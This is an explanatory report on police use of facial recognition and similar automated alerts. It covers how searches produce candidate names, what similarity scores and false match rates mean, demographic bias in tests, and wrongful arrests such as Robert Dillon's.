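# Facial recognition and other automated alerts in policing: leads, grounds for action and safeguards

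## What is the difference between a lead and grounds for police action?

Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with pictures of people the police can identify. The New York City Police Department has used it since 2011, and every police force in England and Wales now uses it. Police also buy software that reads number plates, detects guns in camera footage or detects gunfire in street noise. These programs are all classifiers, meaning they assign a label to sensor data, such as "this face resembles that one" or "this object is a gun". Police departments and their suppliers describe such a label as a lead that an officer still has to check, but officers have stopped, handcuffed and jailed people with little other evidence.

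Suppose a shop camera films a theft, and a search puts one man's driving licence photograph near the top of its results. A detective who then sets out to learn where the man was that afternoon is using the result as a lead. A detective who puts the same result in an application for an arrest warrant, with little other evidence, is using it as grounds for action. The man may never find out about the search if it is used only as a lead, but if it is used as grounds for action, he may be in a cell before anyone asks him where he was.

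### How a search produces a name

A retrospective search begins after the event with a still, called the probe image, from a shop camera, a doorbell or somebody's phone. The software finds the face in it, turns the features into a set of numbers called a template, and from then on uses only templates. Each manufacturer's software builds templates differently. A force that changes its algorithm therefore has to make new templates from all the original photographs, according to *Terminology*, published by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales.

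Next the software compares the probe's template with the template of every picture in the gallery, the collection of known people, and gives each pair a similarity score. A phone that unlocks for its owner's face makes one such comparison, while a police search, which Jones (2026) calls one-to-many in *The Face of Criminality*, can make tens of millions. The pictures with the highest scores become the candidate list. A search that only ranks faces will return candidates even if the offender has no picture in the gallery, because some face always ranks first.

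One facial recognition search in Detroit is unusually well documented because the man it pointed to, Robert Williams, sued over his arrest. Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the search from court papers in *Peepers & Pixels*. The gallery held about 49 million images, including current and expired Michigan driving licence photographs and arrest photographs from across the state. Two recognition programs each returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photograph of Williams came ninth on one list. His current licence photograph was also in the gallery but appeared on neither list, and the second program did not return him at all. An image analyst looked through the 486 candidates, found several features that seemed to match the probe, and picked the expired photograph, which became the investigative lead. The name that reached the detectives therefore depended partly on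 software and partly on one person's judgment.

Some departments have more people review the candidates before a match is reported to the detective. The NYPD's policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), requires a detective to file a request with a case number, and a specialist to check that the purpose is allowed and the picture is good enough to search. The specialist may brighten, crop or rotate the probe but may not alter the face. After the search, the specialist compares each candidate with the probe by eye, checking features such as ears, hairline, scars and tattoos. The detective runs a background check, other specialists review the candidate, and a supervisor gives final approval before a "possible match report" goes into the case file. The gallery is also much narrower than Detroit's. It contains only arrest and parole photographs, and three senior officials must approve any search outside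 it.

In England and Wales, the usual gallery is the Police National Database, which holds custody photographs that forces share. A trained operator reviews the list and passes any likely match to the investigating officer, according to the Home Office guide *Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2025).

### How live facial recognition differs

Live facial recognition reverses the procedure, with police starting from names and looking for the matching faces. Before an operation, they compile a watchlist, a small gallery of people they want to find, and the software makes a template of each picture. A camera on a van or lamppost then films passers-by. According to the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the software detects each face, extracts its template, compares the template with the watchlist and calculates a similarity score. If the score passes a preset threshold, the system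 sends officers an alert with the two pictures side by side. Otherwise, it deletes the passer-by's biometric data immediately.

The police choose the threshold. A high one produces fewer alerts and lets more wanted people walk by; a low one catches more of them and flags more strangers. (What a given score is worth as evidence is a separate matter.)

The larger difference is when the checking happens. A detective with a candidate list can spend a week on records and phone calls before approaching anyone, but an officer with a live alert has only until the person leaves the street. The officer compares the two pictures, which the College calls adjudication, and if they look alike, the next check is to approach the person. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) rules out any action "based only on an alert" and makes the officer's decision depend partly on the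 interaction with the person. This is sensible, but it makes a police encounter part of the check. The College's terms reflect this. A "false alert" is one that staff reject from the pictures alone, while a "confirmed false alert" is one where officers had to engage with someone to learn that they had the wrong person.

South Wales and Gwent police also use a version in between, in which an officer who is already dealing with someone photographs them with a phone app and searches for a name.

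### The ladder of police action

Between reading a search result and putting handcuffs on someone there are several steps, and for the most part the law asks for more as the intrusion grows. In the United States the standards come mainly from the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In outline:

| Action | United States | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
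| Inquiry: checking public records, viewing footage, calling an employer | No suspicion of the person necessary | No suspicion of the person necessary |
| Voluntary questioning | No suspicion necessary, as long as the person is free to refuse or leave | No suspicion necessary; the person need not stay or answer |
| Stop | Reasonable suspicion: specific facts that suggest involvement in crime | No general power to hold a pedestrian just to ask questions; most stops are for a search |
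| Search | Probable cause to expect evidence in the place, usually with a warrant; for a pat-down during a stop, reasonable suspicion that the person is armed and dangerous | In the street, usually reasonable grounds to suspect that the officer will find a particular kind of object; for a home, usually a warrant or an arrest first |
| Arrest | Probable cause: a fair probability, on the known facts, that the person committed a crime | Reasonable grounds to suspect the person of an offence, and to believe that an arrest is necessary |
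| Force | Only what a reasonable officer would use, given the offence, the threat and any resistance | Only what is reasonable in the circumstances |

The English test for both street searches and arrests is suspicion. For searches, the official code of practice, *PACE Code A 2023* (2023), requires that the officer genuinely suspect they will find the object and that the suspicion have an objective basis in facts. An alert can easily make an officer suspicious, but it is harder to say whether it provides that objective basis. The closest older comparison may be the drugs dog, which also cannot be asked to explain its signal. The College of Policing's *Legal basis* advises that it is not good practice to rest a search on a single factor, and gives a dog's indication and the smell of cannabis as examples.

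Neither country has a separate legal threshold for facial recognition. British police currently rely on their general powers. The government has announced plans for a dedicated law and a regulator that could pause deployments, as Biometric Update reported in *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

The use of force only partly follows the rule that more serious police action requires stronger evidence. How much force an officer may use depends less on how good the identification is than on how dangerous the situation looks. Strong evidence that someone stole a watch does not justify drawing a gun, but a message that someone is holding a weapon might, even if the evidence behind it is weak. An alert can therefore lead officers directly to the most serious action, without the steps in between.

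Police can also treat a lead as if it were grounds for action. In February 2024 a live facial recognition system near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with a man on the watchlist who was his brother. Holgate and Farbey (2026) record that the officers doubted they had the right man in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the High Court judgment on a later challenge to the policy. The officers detained and questioned him anyway, made him prove who he was, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

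### What a lead is, and what corroborates it

A lead is information that justifies further inquiry but not, by itself, a stop, an arrest or force. It allows only the steps in the first two rows of the table. Police can look things up, and they can knock on a door and ask questions, as long as the person is free to close the door.

To get any further, police need corroboration, which is evidence for the same conclusion that does not depend on the match. The detective in the shop theft might learn that the man's bank card was used to pay at the next till ten minutes earlier, or that his fingerprint is on the display case. Either would still count if the search had never happened. Having a colleague compare the same two photographs may catch a careless mistake, but the colleague's agreement is not corroboration, because it rests on the same resemblance that put the photograph on the list. Running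 the same probe through the same software again also adds no evidence.

Finding that a candidate has a criminal record does not corroborate a facial recognition match if the gallery holds only arrest and parole photographs, as in New York. Every candidate from such a gallery has a criminal history of some kind, including the wrong ones. A record of using the same unusual method in the same few streets would be stronger evidence, though it would still not place the candidate at this crime.

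"The same conclusion" matters as much as independence because people tend to treat a face match as evidence for three conclusions at once: that two pictures show the same person, that this person was at the scene, and that this person committed the crime. Facial recognition bears directly on the first. The other two depend on when and where someone took the probe image, whether it is what it appears to be, and what the person in it was doing, none of which can be established by comparing faces. For example, a camera above a shop door may film forty customers and one thief. If facial recognition correctly identifies one of the customers, the first two conclusions are true, but the match is not evidence that the customer stole anything.

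In a case from Jacksonville, Florida, the first claim was true and the others were false. An undercover officer was posing online as a 13-year-old girl, and a man on a dating app sent two photographs that seemed to be of himself. The sheriff's office ran them through a state-wide system with about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photographs, got a candidate and arrested him. According to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, the candidate was the man in the photographs, but a sex offender had copied them from his Facebook page. A better algorithm or a more careful analyst would have returned the same name, because the comparison was correct. Investigating who had opened the dating app account, and from what device, might have cleared him.

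In live use, the second claim is settled because the person is in front of the camera. The third depends on why the name was on the watchlist. If a court has issued an arrest warrant, it has already assessed the evidence, and officers mainly need to confirm the person's identity. If the entry concerns something less serious, a correct identification may justify very little police action. During a deployment in Victoria, central London, an alert led officers to question a man briefly and let him go. The police later said that the alert related to court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant (The Star, *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, 2026).

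Other classifiers leave similar gaps. A plate reader compares passing number plates with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. A correct reading shows that a plate was on a road, but not who was driving or whether the list is up to date. Gun detection software labels a shape in a video frame as a gun, but the label does not show whether the person may lawfully carry it. Gunshot sensors are microphones whose software labels a bang as gunfire and estimates where it came from. Even when the label is right, it gives officers only a place and a time, and they may find several people there who had nothing to do with the shooting.

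### The official wording

Written policies commonly treat a facial recognition match as only a lead. Under the NYPD's policy, investigators treat a possible match "as an investigative lead only", and the facial recognition process cannot by itself justify a stop, an arrest or a search warrant. The detective must establish probable cause with other, corroborating evidence, and the report in the case file carries a notice to that effect. The US Department of Justice, in best practices for federal, state, local, tribal and territorial agencies, also limits results to leads and asks agencies to review the top candidates by hand before focusing on one. Such warnings have long been standard in American police policies and on the reports that detectives receive, according to the ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group.

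Vendors write much the same into their contracts. Clearview AI sells searches of more than 50 billion facial images from the public internet. Its March 2026 terms are included in the City of North Port's *Notice of Intent to Award a Sole/Single Source Procurement* (2026), for a purchase by a Florida police department. In them, the company describes its results as "indicative" and does not intend the product as the sole means of establishing anyone's identity. The customer must independently verify a result before relying on it in any legal process. This requirement protects Clearview whether or not the customer carries out the verification that would protect people in the gallery.

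These texts differ in what they forbid. The NYPD forbids a stop based on a match alone. The Justice Department's sentence rules out a match as the only basis for identification or probable cause, but doesn't mention brief stops, which have a lower standard. Clearview's disclaimer covers identity, the first of the three claims, and leaves the customer to work out the rest. The phrase "not the sole basis" is also vague, because it requires a detective to add something without specifying how much or whether it must be independent of the match.

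Some police have tried plainer language. In Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*, Ashbrook, speaking for the police in Bristol, Virginia, said that officers should treat a result from their new Clearview program "like an anonymous tip". American officers already know that such a tip is a reason to investigate, but usually not enough even for a stop unless they find something to corroborate it. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the database that Jacksonville searched, maintains that facial recognition results are never "matches".

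## How much does a face match tell the police?

A face match can be a weak lead even when its score is high. The software often puts a number beside each candidate, and people in a hurry treat it as conclusive. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) cites a press investigation in which some officers treated search results as definitive and called an unverified one a "100% match". Even with a "93 percent match", the chance that the two pictures show the same person may be under 2 percent, because the number does not measure that chance.

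### What a similarity score measures

Each manufacturer chooses its own scale for similarity scores. Patrick Grother works on face recognition at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that tests software from around the world. His *Face Recognition* (2026) lists the scores that four products gave to the same two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart. An Idemia algorithm from 2024 gave 6,803.72 and a Paravision algorithm from 2025 gave 0.4118, both strong matches. Thales and NEC algorithms from 2014 gave 2,521 and 0.562, and both failed to match him.

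Match scores that run from 0 to 1 are easily misread as percentages. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the NEC software used by London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. In the searches of still photographs, no two different people scored above 0.653, apart from one pair of identical twins. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software behind the Police National Database, using the same pictures. At a threshold of 0.70, about a third of the searches for people who were not in the gallery still returned somebody. A "70 percent match" would therefore be good evidence from the NEC software but much weaker evidence from the Cognitec software.

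To find out what a score is worth, testers compare many pairs of pictures of different people and count how many pairs reach it. That share is the false match rate at that threshold. It was below one in two million for Paravision's score of 0.4118. For Thales's score of 2,521 it was 48 percent, so almost half of all pairs of strangers would have scored at least as high as the pictures of Lennon did. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) had to work out separate thresholds for each of four commercial algorithms before comparing them in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*. They set these thresholds at false match rates from one in a thousand down to one in a million. With good pictures, the algorithms missed no more than about 1 percent of true pairs, even at the strictest setting.

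A detective needs to know the chance that two pictures with a given score show the same person, but the false match rate gives the chance that pictures of two different people would score at least that high. To work out the first from the second, the detective also needs to know how many people the software compared with the probe image and how likely it was that the culprit was among them, neither of which is included in the score.

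If the culprit is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, so a search that only ranks faces has a false alarm rate of 100 percent, as Grother points out. A threshold helps because it allows a search to return no candidates. But an operator can lower the threshold and try again. In Grother's sketch of a search with Clearview AI's product, the first attempt, at a threshold of 45, returns nothing, and an optional second attempt at 42 returns two leads.

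### One photograph against 40 million

Suppose the police search a gallery of 40 million people, using a threshold at which the false match rate is one in a million. Suppose also that the culprit is in the gallery in 70 percent of cases and, when present, scores above the threshold 95 percent of the time. These figures are illustrative, but the gallery size is realistic, since the gallery in the Robert Williams case held about 49 million images.

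Each search compares the probe with 40 million faces, so on average about 40 innocent people score above the threshold. Over 1,000 such searches, that makes about 40,000 innocent people. The culprit scores above the threshold in 665 of the searches (1,000 × 0.7 × 0.95). A person drawn at random from everyone above the threshold is therefore the culprit about 1.6 percent of the time (665 out of 40,665).

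The false match rate matters most here, and police can lower it by raising the threshold:

| False match rate | Innocent people above the threshold, per search | Share of people above the threshold who are the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 40 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10 million | 4 | 14% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.4 | 62% |

The last two rows somewhat overstate the software's performance, because they assume that it still finds 95 percent of the culprits. In practice, a stricter threshold misses more of them.

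A smaller gallery also produces fewer innocent lookalikes, but the culprit is less likely to be in it. Suppose police search only 1 million arrest photographs, at the original false match rate, and the chance that the culprit is among them drops to 50 percent. About one innocent person then scores above the threshold in each search, and around 32 percent of the people above it are culprits, but half of the searches cannot find the culprit.

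Detectives start at the top of the list rather than picking a candidate at random. The top candidate is right much more often than 1.6 percent of the time, because a true match usually scores higher than a chance resemblance. If the culprit came first whenever he scored above the threshold, the top candidate would be right in 665 of the 1,000 searches. No ranking could get more than 700 right, because in the other 300 the culprit isn't in the database. With a blurred probe image, he may score no higher than his lookalikes. If he came first in only 200 of the searches, the top candidate would be wrong four times out of five. Candidates lower on the list are even less likely to be the culprit, and the photograph of Williams that a Michigan State Police analyst picked was ninth.

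The same score can be much stronger evidence when police already have a suspect. Suppose a payment record gives one man a 10 percent chance of being the person in the picture, and police compare the picture only with his photograph. In 1,000 such cases, the suspect would be the right man in 100, and 95 of those would score above the threshold. With a false match rate of one in a million, practically none of the other 900 would. A match would therefore make it almost certain that the suspect is the person in the picture.

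That calculation works only if the payment record has nothing to do with his face. If a shop assistant named him because he looks like the man on the video, the one-in-a-million figure does not apply, because it is for random strangers. It does not apply to close relatives either. The identical twins in Mansfield's test scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, which is the usual range for two pictures of one person, and the man on the watchlist in Shaun Thompson's case was his brother. The National Physical Laboratory found that most wrong candidates belong to the same broad group as the person in the probe, so the fact that a candidate is also a white man in his thirties adds very little to the match.

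### A camera in a crowd

Live facial recognition compares each passer-by with a watchlist of a few thousand faces instead of millions, which makes a false match much less likely for any one person. But nearly everybody who walks past is not on the watchlist. Suppose that 100,000 people pass a camera, 10 of them are on the watchlist, and the system detects 9 of those 10 and gives one false alert for every 10,000 faces. It would then give 9 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so about 47 percent of its alerts would be correct.

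If the same software were used on a street where only 2 wanted people passed, about 15 percent of its alerts would be right, compared with 90 percent if 100 wanted people passed. A force's good record at one location therefore reflects the location as well as the software.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives measured figures. The laboratory ran Corsight's software on recordings made in London and Cardiff in 2022, in which volunteers walked repeatedly past police cameras among ordinary crowds. The table applies the results to the example above, with 100,000 passers-by and 10 wanted people.

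| Threshold | Watchlist | Wanted people detected | False alerts | Share of alerts that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 18,000 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 faces | about 34% |
| 60 | 18,000 | 87% | 1 in 20,000 faces | about 63% |
| 55 | 1,800 | 89% | 1 in 57,000 faces | about 84% |

Raising the threshold from 55 to 60 removes most of the false alerts and loses very few detections. Cutting the watchlist to a tenth of its size helps even more, as long as the ten people are still on it.

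The false alert rates are much less certain than they look. The laboratory ran the test with a watchlist of 180,000 and scaled the results down in proportion. At threshold 55 there were only seven false alerts, which came from three people. At 60 there were two, both from the same person. False matches seem to cluster on particular people. One volunteer in Mansfield's test of still photographs scored above 0.6 against five different strangers, and nobody could find a reason. Someone with a face like that who walks past the camera every day could trigger false alerts more often than the average rate of one in 5,700 suggests.

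### Accuracy in the latest tests

On good photographs, the best software now makes very few mistakes. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French manufacturer, announced in August that it came first in NIST's latest tests for every type of mugshot search, including one against a gallery of 12 million people. It also said its errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives rankings but no error rates. As a rough guide, Edakoth and colleagues put the rate at which modern products fail to match two photographs of the same person at under 1 percent, with a false match rate below one in a million, on the kind of pictures that governments collect for identity documents.

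In June 2026, Grother said that a face recognition search succeeds "100% of the time" if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the database photograph is not too old, and the search picture has not been manipulated and has no serious quality problems. He demonstrated this by adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people and searching for it with ten algorithms. Searches using pictures taken years later, including one from 2014 in full profile, returned the portrait in first place with a high score. In a version of the demonstration that used software from about 2023, the most extreme pose was 60 degrees. The newer software still failed on a few pictures, and for one of them the portrait was not among the first 50 candidates.

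One man's photo album cannot establish an error rate, but the conditions are informative because police often cannot meet them. For example, the only photograph police have of a 24-year-old man may be a custody photograph taken when he was 14. A NIST test of a 2024 Clearview algorithm included people whose gallery photographs dated from their early teens and whose probe photographs were ten years newer. The software missed 15.5 percent of the women and 22.3 percent of the men in this group.

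NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warns that its low error rates come from mostly excellent mugshots, taken with a cooperative subject and an attendant present. NIST (2019) reported that for at least 5 percent of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too low to separate true matches from false ones. Although the software has improved a great deal since then, shop cameras still take pictures without an attendant present.

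### What poor images do

Blurred, dark or tiny pictures make the software miss more people. It is less clear whether they also produce more false matches, but Grother shows that they can. When one of two faces is only 32 by 24 pixels, the software can give a high score to two different people. False matches also become more common as the head turns away from the camera. He advises keeping such pictures out of the software.

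Cuellar and colleagues got a different answer from an experiment with synthetic faces. They made 50,000 faces with an image generator so that they could degrade each picture by controlled amounts and turn the head. From these they drew a gallery of 167 faces, roughly matched to the US population by race and sex, and searched it with 167 probes. The gallery contained the right face for 83 of the probes but not for the other 84. They ran the searches with ArcFace, a well-regarded open-source model, at the threshold its developers recommend. They changed one thing at a time (contrast, brightness, motion blur, head angle or resolution) and repeated the procedure 256 times with fresh samples.

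Misses rose as the pictures got worse, most of all with blur and low resolution. False matches were usually most common when the pictures were close to their original quality and fell as quality dropped, apparently because degrading a picture makes it less similar to everyone, including strangers. Low contrast and excessive brightness were exceptions and could produce many false matches. The highest false match rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate.

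The two findings may not conflict, since Grother's examples are extreme and come from different software. The disagreement also matters less than it seems for many police searches, because a falling false match rate protects people only if the system has a threshold and returns nothing below it. The Metropolitan Police's retrospective searches had no threshold when Mansfield tested them, and returned the closest faces. In a search like that, when blur pushes the culprit down the list, a stranger takes his place as a candidate.

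The experiment has other limits. Its gallery was about 240,000 times smaller than the one in the 40 million example, and real footage is usually dark, blurred and badly angled at once. Cuellar and colleagues also conclude that face recognition remains substantially more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even in the worst conditions they tried. They compare a false positive rate of 0.0001 percent for faces with 0.1 percent for fingerprints and about 1 percent for firearms. But the figure for faces comes from one-to-one comparisons of good pictures. At that same rate, one in a million, the search in the example returned 40 innocent people because it made 40 million comparisons.

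### Differences by race, sex and age

Some people are more likely than others to be falsely matched. The clearest recent figures for a police system come from the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Cognitec software. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, aged 12 to 76, and a gallery of about 180,000 custody pictures with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. The second column below shows how often the software found a person who was in the gallery. The others show how often it returned somebody when the person searched for was not in the gallery.

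| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned: all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

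At a threshold of 0.80, the false-match rate for Black men was 0.4 percent, so race alone does not explain the errors. The rate also differed greatly by age, from 5.2 percent for people aged 21 to 29 to 0.1 percent for those over 41. The strictest threshold, 0.90, removed the false matches, but the software was then less likely to find Black volunteers (87 percent) than White (91 percent) or Asian ones (98 percent).

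In a retrospective search, a false match harms someone in the gallery, not the unknown person in the probe image. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also estimated who would wrongly appear as the first candidate if police submitted pictures in proportion to recent arrests. Black women would make up about 1 percent of the people searched for but, at a threshold of 0.70, 9 percent of the wrong first candidates. White men would make up 69 percent of the people searched for and 29 percent of the wrong first candidates. The shares of wrong candidates partly reflect the test gallery, which had equal numbers from each group, unlike any real custody database.

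Live systems show a similar pattern at low thresholds. When Mansfield lowered the NEC threshold to 0.56, 22 of the 33 volunteers who had false alerts were Black, although Black volunteers accounted for only 29 percent of the walks past the camera. At the default of 0.60, the numbers were too small to show a significant difference. With Corsight's software at a threshold of 50 and a watchlist of 18,000, the National Physical Laboratory expected a false alert for about 1 in 375 Black women. The College of Policing suggests keeping the rate below 1 in 1,000.

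At Corsight's threshold of 55, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference and classed the system as equitable. This is weak evidence of equity, because only three people had false alerts at that setting: one Asian man, one Black woman and one Black man. With so few cases, the test could hardly have detected a difference even if one existed.

American figures can be more extreme. For one algorithm, Grother reports false matches in 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for East European men. In the experiment with synthetic faces, Cuellar and colleagues found the highest false match rates among Black people, especially Black women, and often the lowest among White men.

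### Do the best algorithms solve the problem?

Manufacturers and the British government reply that these differences come from older or badly configured software, and there is good evidence for this. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) tested the planned replacement for Cognitec on the same photographs. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981, the software found every person who was in the gallery and returned nobody for those who were not, so error rates did not differ between groups. Even at a deliberately loose threshold, where 5 percent of searches returned a wrong person, the only significant difference in false matches was by age.

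The reply is convincing for clear photographs, such as those an officer takes with a phone, but much less so for pictures from a shop camera, because the test included none. The volunteers' faces were in focus, with their eyes visible and about 200 pixels apart, while the entire face in Grother's low-resolution example is 32 pixels wide. The laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality and that a threshold may need adjusting for each use. In the synthetic-face experiment, degrading the pictures narrowed the gap between groups in false matches but widened the gap in misses. When a search has no threshold, each miss puts the wrong person at the top of the results.

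Another difficulty is that the Police National Database holds more than 19 million pictures, over a hundred times as many as the test gallery, which held about 180,000. Suppose the Idemia software wrongly returned somebody in one out of 10,000 searches of the test gallery. A test with a few thousand searches would probably produce no such errors. If false matches grow in proportion to the gallery, as the laboratory assumes for watchlists, the rate on the full database would be about one search in a hundred.

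Police also have to install the better software and choose a threshold at which it performs well. The national database was running version 5.5 of the Cognitec software when 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The manufacturer said the upgrades in between had greatly reduced bias. The Home Office expected to start using the Idemia algorithm during 2026.

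The threshold decision is more troubling, because police chiefs knew about the bias when they chose to return to a lower threshold. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that the chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced it. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month.

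The forces had a valid complaint, since some of the lost leads must have been correct, particularly where the probe image was poor. But nobody has published how many were correct, so it is unclear whether the drop from 56 to 14 percent removed mostly correct leads or mostly false ones. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, though it is not known how many people they had questioned after a false match. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to disclose the threshold then in use, so people who came up in a search could not find out which row of the Cognitec table applied to them.

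## How have face matches led to the arrest of the wrong person?

Police in the United States have arrested at least 15 people since 2019 after a facial recognition search pointed to the wrong person, according to a June 2026 count by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents some of them. The count appears in the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), which announced a lawsuit by one of those arrested, Robert Dillon. At least one more case has become public since then. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024. He is not on the ACLU's list.

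### Who counts, and what the count misses

The ACLU counts publicly known cases in which police relied on a wrong search result. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU named the first 14 people in April 2026, and Jalil Richardson became the fifteenth. Most cases become public through a lawsuit or a reporter, often years after the arrest. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in Dillon's lawsuit lists many of the earlier cases, with the date of each arrest and the date it became public. The gap was four months for Trevis Williams in New York, more than three years for Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis, and nearly five years for Kimberlee Williams, whom police arrested in Oklahoma. The ACLU's count is therefore probably still missing arrests from the last two or three years.

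Kimberlee Williams, who spent six months in jail, might easily never have learned why police suspected her. After a series of frauds at bank branches in Maryland, an investigator at the bank's headquarters sent a picture of the suspect to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list, still unidentified, ran a facial recognition search and sent back Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition, but told police in two others only that somebody had "recognized" her. According to Yu and Wessler, the police then concealed the search from the court when they applied for a warrant.

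If police don't disclose a search, the defendant can't challenge it and outsiders can't count it. *Incident 815* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes police departments across the country that did not tell defendants about facial recognition searches. The 15 also leave out people who dispute their convictions, such as Willie Allen Lynch. Jacksonville police arrested him in 2015 over a $50 drug sale, after a search with a poor photograph. He maintained that the match was false but could not get the records he needed to contest it.

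Other tallies are lower, partly because they are older. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) summarises a Washington Post investigation that found at least eight cases by January 2025. Going by the dates in Dillon's complaint, at least seven of the ACLU's 15 cases were public by then, so the two counts roughly agree. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine cases as of March 2026. About a dozen of the ACLU's cases were public by then, so the Federation probably used an older list or a stricter test of what counts as documented.

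None of these numbers is an error rate, because nobody has published how many searches end in an arrest or how many of those arrests are mistaken. Without those figures, the count of 15 known arrests in seven years cannot show whether wrongful arrests are rare or common. It is small compared with the number of searches. Florida's state-wide system alone runs more than 8,000 a month, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026), the first version of Dillon's lawsuit.

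### Robert Dillon

Dillon's case is the clearest example of how a weak lead becomes an arrest, because his lawyers have described the investigation almost day by day. Much of their account quotes police reports and the warrant application. Other parts are allegations, some made "upon information and belief", which means that a party thinks something is true but cannot yet prove it.

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 whether she wanted to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. The next morning an officer watched the restaurant's security footage. His report includes two pictures he took with his phone, apparently of the monitor. The man's face in them is small, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

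The police had better leads than the face match. The man collected his food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered through the app, which requires an account with contact or payment details. The restaurant manager told the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, that the man was a "regular customer" she had seen several times before, so older footage might have shown him more clearly. Dillon's lawyers believe that the police never asked for the order records or the older footage.

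O'Connell instead searched local booking photographs and the sex offender registry, found nobody, and sent the pictures to neighbouring forces. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through a facial recognition program. On 15 December he told O'Connell that they showed "a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. The lawyers allege that the sergeant did not tell O'Connell that this was only a lead, how many other candidates the search had returned, or how they had scored.

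It is unclear which program produced the 93, and without knowing that, the score is almost meaningless because each manufacturer uses its own scale. Dillon's lawyer, Nathan Freed Wessler, described the search to the public radio station WUSF in June 2026, and WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) identifies the program as FACES, the statewide system run by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office. The original complaint also named FACES and listed the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant. The amended complaint, filed a month later, drops the sheriff and no longer names the system.

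O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. As Dillon remembers it, the officer said he was looking at the mugshot and the video and was "convinced it was you". Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, apart from passing the exit on the highway, and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose, and he offered to cooperate. Afterwards he called the Fort Myers police and then the Jacksonville Beach police, and people at both told him that O'Connell's call sounded like a hoax or a scam. According to the complaint, O'Connell never recorded the conversation in the case file.

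In January 2024 an officer showed the restaurant manager six photographs, one of Dillon and five of fillers (people known to be innocent). She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". She had been in the restaurant that night, more than two months earlier, but was busy and had not heard everything the man said to the girl. Nobody showed the girl any photographs.

Two days later an analyst reported that no plate reader in the county had recorded either of Dillon's two vehicles on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This is weak evidence of innocence, since a car can miss the cameras and a man can travel without his car. It is stronger when combined with the manager's remark, because a regular customer who lived 300 miles from the restaurant would have to make the trip often, and nothing suggested that Dillon had ever made it.

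The file then lay untouched for six months. On 31 July 2024 O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. The application gave the 93 percent match and the manager's choice, and pointed out that she had chosen the same man as the software. It left out, according to the complaint:

- the plate reader results
- the manager's description of the man as a regular customer, and the distance to Dillon's home
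- Dillon's denial, and his scar
- the poor quality of the pictures
- the department's own rule that search results are "strictly investigative leads"

The judge therefore saw two pieces of evidence that agreed with each other and none that disagreed. Even the agreement was worth less than it seemed, because Dillon was in the lineup only as a result of the search. (A later section deals with why lineups of this kind mislead.)

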